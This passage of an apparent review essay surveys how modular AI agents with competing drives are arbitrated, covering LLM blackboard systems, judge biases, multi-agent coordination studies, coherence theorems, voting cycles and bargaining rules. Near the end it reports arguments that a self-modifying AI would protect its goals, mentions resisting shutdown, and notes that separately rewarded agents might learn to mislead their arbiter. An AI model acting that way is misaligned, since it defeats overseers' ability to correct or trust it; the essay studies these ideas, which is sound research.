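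The selector's weights changed sensibly as the task progressed. In the larger locked room, the agent usually opened the door with its eleventh action, and the weights then shifted from the unlocking skill towards the module that learned from scratch. For dangerous situations, however, the paper proposes letting the rules block an action regardless of the learned weights. The designer thus restores a fixed priority where a mistake by the arbiter would do the most harm, but the rules protect the agent only from the dangers they cover.

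*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* tested its learned arbiter in a world with food, obstacles and a moving predator. After training, one of the four parts almost always had nearly all the control. The training method directly rewarded this concentration, so the result does not show that selecting one part at a time is the best strategy. Over six runs, the modular controller averaged −2,799 points per episode, compared with −3,778 for a single network with memory and −4,728 for a simple network without memory.

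This result is weaker than the ranking suggests. The modular controller beat the network with memory by 979 points, about the same as the standard deviation of its own results (964). The other two controllers varied less from run to run. An experiment with three runs had given much better averages (−515, −987 and −2,880), and in it the modular controller had varied least, so the amount of variation is also uncertain. All the controllers in the six-run experiment also handled the predator badly. Each step within the predator's range subtracted at least 25 points, and even the best average implies dozens of such steps per episode.

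The reward for the whole controller combined 10 points for reaching food with the penalties for obstacles and the predator, so the designer had decided how much eating counted relative to escaping before the arbiter learned anything.

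## Language models that judge written proposals

The arbiters described so far work with numbers, rankings or single actions. An arbiter can also be a large language model that reads a written case from each module. In the delivery robot, Delivery might write that the parcel is due in four minutes, Recharge that the battery will last another ten minutes, and Caution that six people are standing in the corridor. The arbiter could choose one of the proposed actions or one that no module proposed, such as taking the side corridor past the charger.

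The arbiter still has to weigh a possible collision against a late parcel, even though written arguments seem to avoid the problem of reward scales, since doubling Caution's rewards would not change the number of people in the corridor. The arbiter's choice depends on its instructions and on whatever habits the model acquired in training, so nobody can read the trade-off from a formula.

### One question on a language-model blackboard

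*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) introduces LbMAS, a system that answers exam-style questions. It consists of agents, meaning language models that each have a role written into their prompt.

1. A language model reads the question and describes several experts who might help. Each description becomes an agent. Five more agents have fixed roles: planner, critic, conflict-resolver, cleaner and decider.
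2. The control unit, another language model, reads the question, the blackboard and the agents' descriptions, and selects the agents for this round.
3. Each selected agent reads the whole blackboard and responds. The critic points out errors, for example, and the cleaner deletes redundant messages. If two agents contradict each other, the conflict-resolver sends them to a private part of the blackboard to discuss it.
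4. If the control unit has selected the decider, and the decider finds enough on the blackboard to answer the question, it posts the answer and the process stops. Otherwise a new round begins.
5. If there is still no answer after four rounds, every agent gives one, and the system picks the answer most similar to all the others.

Two models therefore share the arbiter's job. The control unit selects the contributors, as the scheduler did in Hearsay-II, and the decider selects the answer.

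LbMAS averaged 81.7 per cent over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The best fixed multi-agent system averaged 80.6 per cent, and a single Qwen-2.5-72B model reasoning step by step averaged 80.1. LbMAS randomly gave each agent either Qwen or Llama-3.1-70B. On one of the mathematics tests, this mixture scored 72.8 per cent, Qwen alone scored 76.4, and LbMAS with Qwen in every role scored 78.6. Mixing the models did not help on that test because Llama was much weaker at mathematics.

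Han and Zhang also removed the control unit and let each agent decide whether to respond. Accuracy on three tests changed by about half a percentage point or less, but the system used roughly three to four times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The control unit had saved money by leaving agents out.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from large collections of data files. One helper searches the web, and each of the others studies one group of files in advance. The main agent posts a request without naming a helper. Each helper replies if it can contribute, using a separate board that the other helpers cannot read. The main agent may use or ignore the replies, and it must finish within ten actions.

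The researchers compared this with a main agent that assigned tasks to the same helpers by name. The table shows the average percentage score across three benchmarks.

| Model | Main agent assigns tasks | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6 | 31.4 |

Salemi and colleagues attribute the gain to letting helpers volunteer, since the main agent then does not need information about which helper has which files. However, the volunteer system cost 1.8 times as much per question in a sample of 50, and the other system did not get the same budget, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

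Some systems use a blackboard without having competing proposals. In *AgentsCAD* (2026), which checks designs for 3D printing, agents read and write a shared record in a fixed order, so they don't compete for control.

### Roles and drives

LbMAS instructs its critic to find errors but does not reward it for finding them or penalize it when the other agents ignore it. All the agents have the same goal, which is to answer one question correctly. They therefore resemble Hearsay-II's knowledge sources more than modules with drives. None of the blackboard systems above trains its agents on separate rewards.

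*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) makes the related criticism that agents sharing a passive blackboard need an outside trigger or a fixed sequence, because they have no mechanism for starting or interrupting tasks themselves. A homeostatic module has such a mechanism, since its need grows whether or not anyone asks it a question.

A language model told to argue for recharging can write a persuasive case even when the battery is nearly full. A trained Recharge module would make a weaker claim as the battery filled, because further charging would bring it less reward. A designer could put the battery level in the language model's prompt, but the strength of the argument would still depend partly on how well the model writes. Training each agent on its own reward would create something closer to a drive, but it could also teach agents to mislead the arbiter.

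The written argument for a proposal may also not be the reason the agent made it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that when copies of one model debate, the chain of reasoning they write often did not produce the answer in any defensible sense. It criticises earlier studies for testing whether debate improves answers but not whether it improves the reasoning behind them. An arbiter that chooses the best-argued proposal may therefore be judging text that had little to do with how the agent arrived at the proposal.

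### How far the agents differ

Additional agents are most useful when they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time on one set of tests. Some pairs of models with no publicly known connection agreed even more often, and accurate models tended to agree more than inaccurate ones.

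A vote among models works less well when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the right proposal was nearly always available, but the vote failed to select it on about 14 per cent of questions. Some of the agreement comes from the format, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong options.

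Forecasts do not have that limitation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Errors can also correlate because forecasters are predicting the same events. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information.

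These studies measure shared mistakes rather than shared preferences. Two copies of a model could be prompted to argue for different actions and still both overestimate how long the battery will last. The arbiter would then receive two proposals that disagree about what to do, but neither would correct the error about the battery. If the arbiter is a third copy, it may make the same error.

### What a model judge favours

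A language model that compares texts can favour one for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two of the best-known biases. Position bias is a preference that depends on the order of the responses, and self-preference is a judge's preference for its own outputs. The paper's title indicates that labels attributing a text to the judge or to another model can also bias the verdict.

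*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested for these tendencies in judges that process images as well as text. When the researchers reversed the order of two responses, some judges kept their preferences much more consistently than others. The judges were even more vulnerable to length, which the researchers tested by offering them a wordier version of a response with the same meaning. They also tended to give their own responses higher scores.

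The direction of a bias can differ between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised padding but rewarded more complete answers. Judges also varied in which model families they preferred, and did not always favour their own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines self-preference in open-ended tasks and tries to reduce it by addressing two possible causes, the style of the responses and the data used in the later stages of training.

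In the delivery robot, these habits could act as an unwritten arbitration rule. If the prompt always lists Caution's argument first and the arbiter favours the first argument, Caution gets some priority that the designer didn't intend. If Caution writes three paragraphs and Recharge writes one sentence, the difference in length can distort the choice, much as a difference in reward scale distorts a sum of rewards. If Delivery uses the same base model as the arbiter, the arbiter may favour its style. A designer can shuffle the arguments, limit their length and remove names, but style is harder to remove.

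Giving the judge time to reason may not solve the problem. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested models on 856 pairs of critiques of 255 arguments, a task closer to an arbiter's than judging answers to mathematics problems. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes improved the models' judgements and sometimes made them worse.

An experiment by Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. They had a model write several solutions to each of 50 difficult exam questions, then compared ways of turning those solutions into one answer. The same model judged the solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

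| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no judge | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 |
| The model picks one solution | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 |
| The model reads all solutions and writes an answer | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 |

When DeepSeek was the judge, picking a solution beat the majority vote by more than nine points. When Gemma was the judge, picking a solution did worse than writing a single solution without judging. Gemma did far better when it read the same kind of material and wrote its own answer. With 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are large enough to suggest that no one method suits every model.

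Meng and Zhang also built a coordinator that decides when to request another solution, when to compare solutions and when to accept one. A separate call to the model then tries to refute the accepted solution, and if it succeeds, the search continues. This system scored 60.7, 50.0 and 75.3 per cent with the three models. At about the same cost, it did roughly as well as the best simpler method for each model, and its main advantage was that it never fell far behind that method.

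### When a coordinator helps

Cemri and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known study of how such systems fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they sorted 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types of failure, which fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. An earlier version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. It found that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problems, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

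*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better base models would not be enough either, because even organisations of capable people can fail if their structure is flawed. A catalogue of failures in 2025 cannot confirm this prediction about future models.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in forecasting. In one case, criticism among the agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Formatting errors, which are unrelated to disagreement, can also cause failures. When *MASLab* (2025) ran an existing multi-agent system on a small model, such errors caused more than half of the system's failures on two tests by preventing it from producing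 an answer.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 combinations of model, task and design, using the same tools and a matched computing budget. The table gives the average success rate for three of the designs on four of the six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Central coordinator | Agents that debate |
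|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | about 0.62 | 0.664 |
| Web research | 0.318 | about 0.32 | 0.347 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.332 |

Financial analysis benefited because several agents could examine different sources at the same time. With a central coordinator, the agents did 81 per cent better than a single agent. Agents that never communicated, whose results the system simply joined together, still did 57 per cent better, so parallel work may account for most of the gain.

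Planning got worse because the steps depended on one another. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and made the wall. In the multi-agent version, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the computing budget.

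Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. The statistical model behind this threshold explains a little over a third of the variation in performance. The researchers also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents but only 4.4 with a central coordinator. These factors estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the coordinator helped much less than those factors suggest.

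That limit looks less general with newer models. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, removed the coordinator. Their agents claim tasks from a shared queue, post findings immediately and correct one another's mistakes. On ten long tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time both alone and when it coordinated helpers. Two agents without a coordinator succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 81.7 per cent alone, 80.0 with a coordinator and 93.3 for two agents without one.

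The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only ten tasks, each worth ten points. But the results suggest that strong models can benefit from working together, even when a coordinator does not make them more accurate. Coordinating helpers made Astra 1.34 times as fast at 2.9 times the cost, but made Opus slower and more expensive. The design without a coordinator avoids arbitration because each agent submits its own complete solution. A delivery robot cannot avoid arbitration this way because it has only one body and must choose between delivering the parcel and recharging.

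### Voices inside one model

A single language model can also produce text that resembles an argument. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, often with remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right." *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) claims that these models reason better because they simulate an exchange among several perspectives, and cites Minsky's society of mind as a precedent.

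Researchers collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models, including close relatives of both. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted features of conversation in each text. Adjusted for length, the share of texts in which the model asked and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary relative, and the share with shifts of perspective was about 21 points higher.

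Gemini also divided each text into voices and described their personalities and expertise. To test this method, the researchers removed the speakers' names from transcripts of human debates. Gemini assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69 per cent in debates with four.

The strongest evidence that conversational features affect performance comes from an intervention on a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers found an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" When they amplified it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Amplification also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, so the improvement may come partly from more checking, which does not require several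 perspectives.

In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 58 per cent, and its reasoning came to include more questions and conflicting views. Models first trained on examples written as conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues. The models had only three billion parameters and the tasks were simple, but the experiment supports the claim that training for accuracy can produce conversation-like reasoning.

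None of this shows that the voices have separate drives. Training rewarded the whole model for correct answers, not individual voices. The debate test shows that Gemini can often tell real speakers apart, but a single novelist can also write dialogue for distinct characters. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evidence for separate drives would have to show, for example, that each voice consistently favours a different outcome and that researchers can weaken one preference without changing the others.

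The experiments did not identify an arbiter either. The same network generates the objection, the reply and the conclusion, and no separate component receives the voices' proposals and selects one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes work by Gurnee and colleagues that found a small set of active concepts in language models, a few dozen at a time, which functions somewhat like a shared workspace. But information reaches it as it passes through the network's layers, and no self-contained modules feed into it.

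## Whether the whole behaves like one agent

A system with several drives may still act as if it had a single goal. The test is whether its choices are *coherent*, meaning that one consistent ranking of outcomes could explain them all. Counting its modules does not settle this. For example, suppose the delivery robot chooses recharging over waiting, and delivering over recharging. If its choices are coherent, it will not also choose waiting over delivering under the same conditions.

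Most choices involve chance, so a ranking of guaranteed outcomes is not enough. The usual standard is *expected utility*, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) lists four conditions on a system's preferences.

- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the system prefers one of them or is indifferent.
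- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if the system prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of A to a 50 per cent chance of B when the other 50 per cent is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other probability.
- *Continuity*: if the system prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another such gamble is worse than B.

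A system whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its internal structure. A system made of ten modules and an arbiter can therefore count as one agent.

Coherent behaviour can still be useless. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a system stays between two goals forever because each module's values are calculated as if its preferred action will be taken at the next step. This behaviour is consistent with a ranking that puts "stay put" at the top. But the system does badly by the modules' own values, since reaching either goal would be better for one module and no worse for the other. A useful test therefore has to measure how well the system does by those values, as well as whether its behaviour is consistent.

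### Adding up utilities with fixed weights

Suppose the arbiter scores each outcome with a weighted sum of the modules' utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the weights never change, every outcome gets one number, so the arbiter's ranking is complete and has no cycles. This also holds when outcomes are uncertain, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. An arbiter that picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the modules' expected utilities therefore maximises the expected value of U, and the whole system meets all four conditions.

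The economist John Harsanyi showed in the 1950s that, under certain assumptions, a society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) states the theorem in these terms, but it applies equally to a system and its modules. The theorem assumes that the modules and the whole system all rank risky prospects by expected utility, using the same given probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto principle, which says that if every module prefers one prospect to another, so does the system.

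An example with two modules shows how another rule fails.

| Outcome | Delivery's utility | Caution's utility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the system's utility is the lower of the two modules' utilities, and it can either take R or toss a coin between P and Q. The toss has an expected utility of 5 for each module, so both rank it above R. But for the system, the toss has an expected utility of 0 and R has a utility of 4, so it chooses R. If the system's utility were instead a weighted sum of the modules' utilities, it would choose the toss for any positive weights.

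The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling Caution's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight, so the problem of how to scale rewards arises again. The theorem also assumes, rather than shows, that the system ought to maximise expected utility. With equal weights, a system that sums utilities is indifferent between P, Q and the coin toss, although only the toss gives both modules a chance.

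### How a vote can go in circles

Circular majorities, like the one among the delivery robot's modules earlier, can also make a system waste resources. Suppose three modules vote on three outcomes. Module 1 ranks them X, Y, Z, module 2 Y, Z, X, and module 3 Z, X, Y. The system has Y and will use 1 unit of battery charge to make any swap that a majority favours.

| Swap | In favour | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
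| Y for X | Modules 1 and 3 | 1 |
| X for Z | Modules 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Z for Y | Modules 1 and 2 | 3 |

The system is back where it started with 3 units less charge, and it will accept the same three swaps again. Economists call such a sequence of trades a *money pump*. Each module's ranking is consistent, and the circular preference comes only from the voting rule. Omohundro (2009) remarks in *AGI-08 Talk* that irrational behaviour in a whole often comes from conflict between rational parts. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving between them without ending up better off.

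A system of competing drives can keep returning to the same place, worse off each time, without anyone exploiting it. The drives of Minsky's dithering animal did not vote, but it still kept returning to the food hungrier and thirstier than before.

The arbiter could stop the circle by holding only two votes, but then the order of voting decides the outcome. If the modules choose between X and Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If they choose between Y and Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. Whoever sets the order would have as much influence as a module.

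### A committee in which every member has a veto

A stricter voting rule avoids the money pump. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the other's topping is included. They change their pizza only if neither member would be worse off. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But if they are offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they have.

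This committee's preferences are incomplete, but they cannot form a cycle. Every swap the committee accepts makes some member better off and none worse off, counting any price as part of the swap. Each accepted swap therefore raises the total of the members' utilities, so the committee can never return to its starting point.

Wentworth shows that, conversely, any set of preferences without cycles over finitely many outcomes matches the choices of some committee with vetoes. The fewest members such a committee needs is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is 2 in the pizza example. The result is about behaviour, so a single program with incomplete preferences could act like a committee without containing any modules.

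His main real-world example is a financial market. Traders swap only when both sides gain, and their wealth changes as they trade. The market's later choices depend on who has become rich, even if prices return to their old levels. A modular robot could work similarly if each module paid for control from its own budget. Two robots in the same corridor with the same battery level might then act differently because the Delivery module in one had already spent its budget. An observer who could not see the budgets would find their behavior inconsistent.

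Vetoes protect every module, but they can keep the robot from switching to the action with the best total. In the delivery robot's table, that action is the side corridor, which scores 8 for Delivery, 5 for Recharge and 7 for Caution. If the robot is already recharging, the Recharge module vetoes the side corridor because it would lose 1 point, although Delivery would gain 1 and Caution 3. If the robot is waiting, Caution vetoes the change for the same loss. With this table, the robot would continue with whatever it was doing.

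### Thornley's criticism of coherence arguments

Many writers on AI claim that any agent that does not maximise expected utility, not just one with circular preferences, will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. They argue that a very capable system would avoid such strategies and would therefore maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none of them supports it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if it meets the four conditions, but it is not about dominated strategies. Another, the complete class theorem, is about them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

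Thornley focuses on completeness. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish a missing preference from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. If this person starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, they end up a dollar poorer.

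The person's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the person would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. He argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can plan for them. Wentworth's committee would instead avoid the loss by declining both swaps.

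One reader replied with a short theorem. Suppose a system has a price for every possible swap, and no cycle of swaps loses it money. If it would pay to swap X for Y and Y for Z, it must demand payment to swap Z for X. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. It also assumes completeness, because the system must be able to price every swap. The reader agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's definition but found the definition odd, because a plain-English summary need not list every condition. By then they agreed about the mathematics and differed mainly over whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

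Bales also finds a gap in the case for continuity, which matters for arbiters with strict priorities. Suppose the delivery robot would rather deliver a parcel today than tomorrow, but puts avoiding collisions before everything else. It will wait until tomorrow to avoid any risk of a collision today, even one in a billion. No ordinary utility function fits this pattern, because the robot would then have to accept some sufficiently small risk. Yet nobody can guarantee that such a robot will lose, since each delay reduces its risk of a collision. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and sees no strong reason to expect every advanced system to avoid it. On completeness, he leans the other way from Thornley and suspects that an argument from exploitation succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

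Weaker versions of the argument survive. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that these considerations push systems toward goal-directed behavior, though this doesn't prove that systems must end up goal-directed. Coherence also does not determine what the goals are. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, notes that three pizza toppings have at least six consistent orderings, any of which would stop someone from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

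### Bargaining instead of adding

A committee with vetoes considers one change at a time. Its members could do better by bargaining over the whole set of options, with an agreed fallback if they fail to reach a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. If dᵢ is what module i would get from the fallback, the arbiter chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

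among the options that leave no module below its fallback. Like the simple product of values, this rule makes the same choice if one module's utilities double. Unlike the simple product, it also makes the same choice if all of a module's utilities rise by a constant, because the module's fallback rises by the same amount.

The choice of fallback can matter more than the rule. The table uses the delivery robot's four actions: deliver, recharge, wait and take the side corridor.

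| If the modules fail to agree | Fallback for Delivery, Recharge and Caution | Nash's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shuts down, which is worth 0 to each | 0, 0, 0 | Side corridor |
| A randomly chosen module takes control | 6.67, 4, 4 | Side corridor |
| The robot waits | 3, 5, 8 | Wait |
| The robot delivers | 10, 1, 0 | Deliver |

Waiting is already the best outcome for Caution, so if the robot stands still whenever its modules disagree, Caution can block every alternative. This rule gives Caution control of the robot, though a designer may think of it as a neutral safety measure.

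Nash's rule protects a module from being left with nothing. In Humphrys's example with seven modules, summing their values selected an action worth 0 to module A and 5 to each of the others over one worth 10 to A and 3 to each of the others. If the fallback is 0 for every module, the products are 0 and 7,290, so Nash's rule selects the second action. But the protection is weak, because if the first action were worth just 0.5 to A, its product would be about 7,813 and Nash's rule would select it.

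A bargaining system does not always maximise expected utility. With the outcomes P and Q from the earlier table and a fallback of 0, the product is 0 for either outcome but 5 × 5 = 25 for a coin toss between them. The system therefore prefers the toss to either result, which violates the independence axiom. After the coin lands on P, the same calculation favours tossing again. If each toss uses a small amount of resources, the system could keep spending them on new tosses unless it commits to accepting the first result.

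Scott Garrabrant accepts this break with independence in his work on geometric rationality. His method raises each module's utility to the power of that module's weight and multiplies the results, giving a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights and the robot's three original actions, recharging wins. If Caution has half the weight and the other modules a quarter each, waiting wins by 5.6 to 5.1. Like Nash's rule, the method heavily penalizes any option that leaves a module with almost nothing. But it needs a meaningful zero for each module's utility, and choosing that zero amounts to choosing a fallback.

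The moral parliament began as a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks that theory is to be true. They favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so a minority always has something to trade.

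If the delivery robot's modules had equal numbers of delegates and each group voted for its favourite, their expected values would be 6.67, 4 and 4. All three do better by agreeing to vote for the side corridor, which gives them 8, 5 and 7. The parliament protects small groups from permanent defeat, and larger rewards don't give a module more seats. If the delegates make no deal, the outcome is a lottery among favourites, so the rule assumes that this lottery is tolerable and that delegates keep the deals they make. When the parliament is used for moral theories, each theory's seats depend on the probability that it is true. A drive such as recharging isn't true or false, so a designer would have to choose each module's number of seats directly.

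Some resources can be divided without a lottery. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. A robot could divide its time between charging and deliveries in the same way, but if it switched too often, it would lose too much time to travel.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, applies the idea to minds in general. In *Coalitional agency* he suggests that increasingly intelligent systems might not converge on maximising a single quantity, partly because they may protect the goals they already have. Such a system would be a coalition whose members keep their existing goals and all influence its decisions. The proposal is a research direction without a fixed bargaining rule, so it leaves open what happens when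 the members cannot agree.

A coalition could become fully coherent simply by picking one module at random and letting it make every later decision. In the corridor example, however, this random choice again gives the modules expected values of 6.67, 4 and 4, and each would get more from the side corridor. Coherence alone is therefore a poor reason for modules to give up bargaining.

### Pressure towards a single utility function

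In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and the talk based on it, Omohundro argues that a system able to rewrite itself would still end up with one utility function.

1. A change to the system's own program affects everything it does later, so it has a reason to find out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything.
2. Its goals may conflict. A machine that wants to play both chess and checkers, for example, has to weigh one against the other, and a utility function records the weights.
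3. Inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Competitors and natural selection punish only the weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting, but a system that examines itself can look for all of them.
4. Once it has a utility function, it will protect it, because a later version with other goals would work against the present ones.

Omohundro adds that the system will remove an inconsistency only if doing so does not take too many resources. This matters because a robot that might lose a cent a year to a money pump has little reason to redesign its arbiter. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem does not by itself show that a system will be driven to become a maximiser, and that real agents can only approximate one. Omohundro also treats the system's present goals as if they belonged to a single point of view. In a modular system, the existing arbiter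 has to accept a proposal to merge the drives, and each module may gain or lose by the merger.

Wentworth has since changed his mind about committees with vetoes. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that the members would gain by making a contract, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) makes the argument. In its example, two people, John and David, share a pizza, and each can veto a swap.

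| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 100 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy, and on another 100 they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they never swap, and John's total is 300 and David's is 400. If both promise in advance not to use these vetoes, they eat anchovy on 100 evenings and pepperoni on the other 100, which raises John's total to 400 and David's to 500.

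The promise can leave David worse off if one kind of offer is more common. With 300 evenings of the second kind instead of 100, his total would fall from 1,000 to 900. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by giving David a one-in-three chance of giving way on each of those evenings. On average, the pair then eat anchovy as often as before, and 100 evenings of mushroom become 100 of pepperoni, so both members gain 100. The essay concludes that the members keep making such contracts until the group acts like a maximiser of one utility function. This would be a problem for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to stop an AI from resisting shutdown.

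The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Thornley's policy protects an agent that knows which trades are coming. John and David gain because they commit before they know which offer they will get on a given evening. An agent with incomplete preferences may therefore avoid a sure loss but still miss an expected gain.

A more general result shows when modules could be merged without leaving any of them worse off. Suppose the robot can follow any policy or choose between policies at random, and each module has an expected total under each option. If no other option would help one module without hurting another, the current option has the highest weighted sum of these totals for some set of weights. So whatever the modules get now, some set of weights would give each of them at least as much, although the robot may have to break ties in a particular way. Trading influence across situations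 could raise the modules' totals. For example, caution could have less influence in empty corridors, where this would barely reduce its total, in return for more influence in crowds.

The modules would agree to merge only if they could get those weights. If a random module currently takes control at each step, all three gain from a merger with equal weights, which selects the side corridor. But if Caution currently has priority, the robot waits, and Caution would lose a point here under the same merger, so it would lose by agreeing unless it gained enough in other situations. Caution could protect its position here with a weight more than five times that of the others, but then the robot would keep waiting and the other modules would gain nothing in the corridor.

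Differing forecasts are another obstacle, because the result assumes that the modules agree on probabilities. Suppose Delivery and Caution must divide ten hours of control tomorrow. Delivery puts the chance of a clear corridor at 80 per cent, and Caution puts it at 20. If Delivery gets all ten hours when the corridor is clear and Caution gets them when it is crowded, each expects eight hours, compared with five from an even split. Both would prefer this bet, but a system with fixed weights has no reason to give more control to whichever module forecast correctly. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets and insurance might repair the argument, but acknowledges that bargaining could break down.

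The essay also challenges economists, most of whom deny that real markets behave like one agent. If traders could gain from further contracts, someone could earn money by arranging them. But those contracts may be missing only because arranging and enforcing them costs more than it brings in. Modules face a similar difficulty, since a module that only reports Q-values cannot make a promise or hold another module to one. A designer or a training process could merge the drives without any module's agreement, using an overall score to set the weights.

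## How the design can fail in a more capable system

While the drives stay separate, the system judges a plan by several standards, so a plan that does extremely well by one can still fail by another. Some safety researchers value this feature, and merging the drives into one utility function would remove it.

### The case for separate drives

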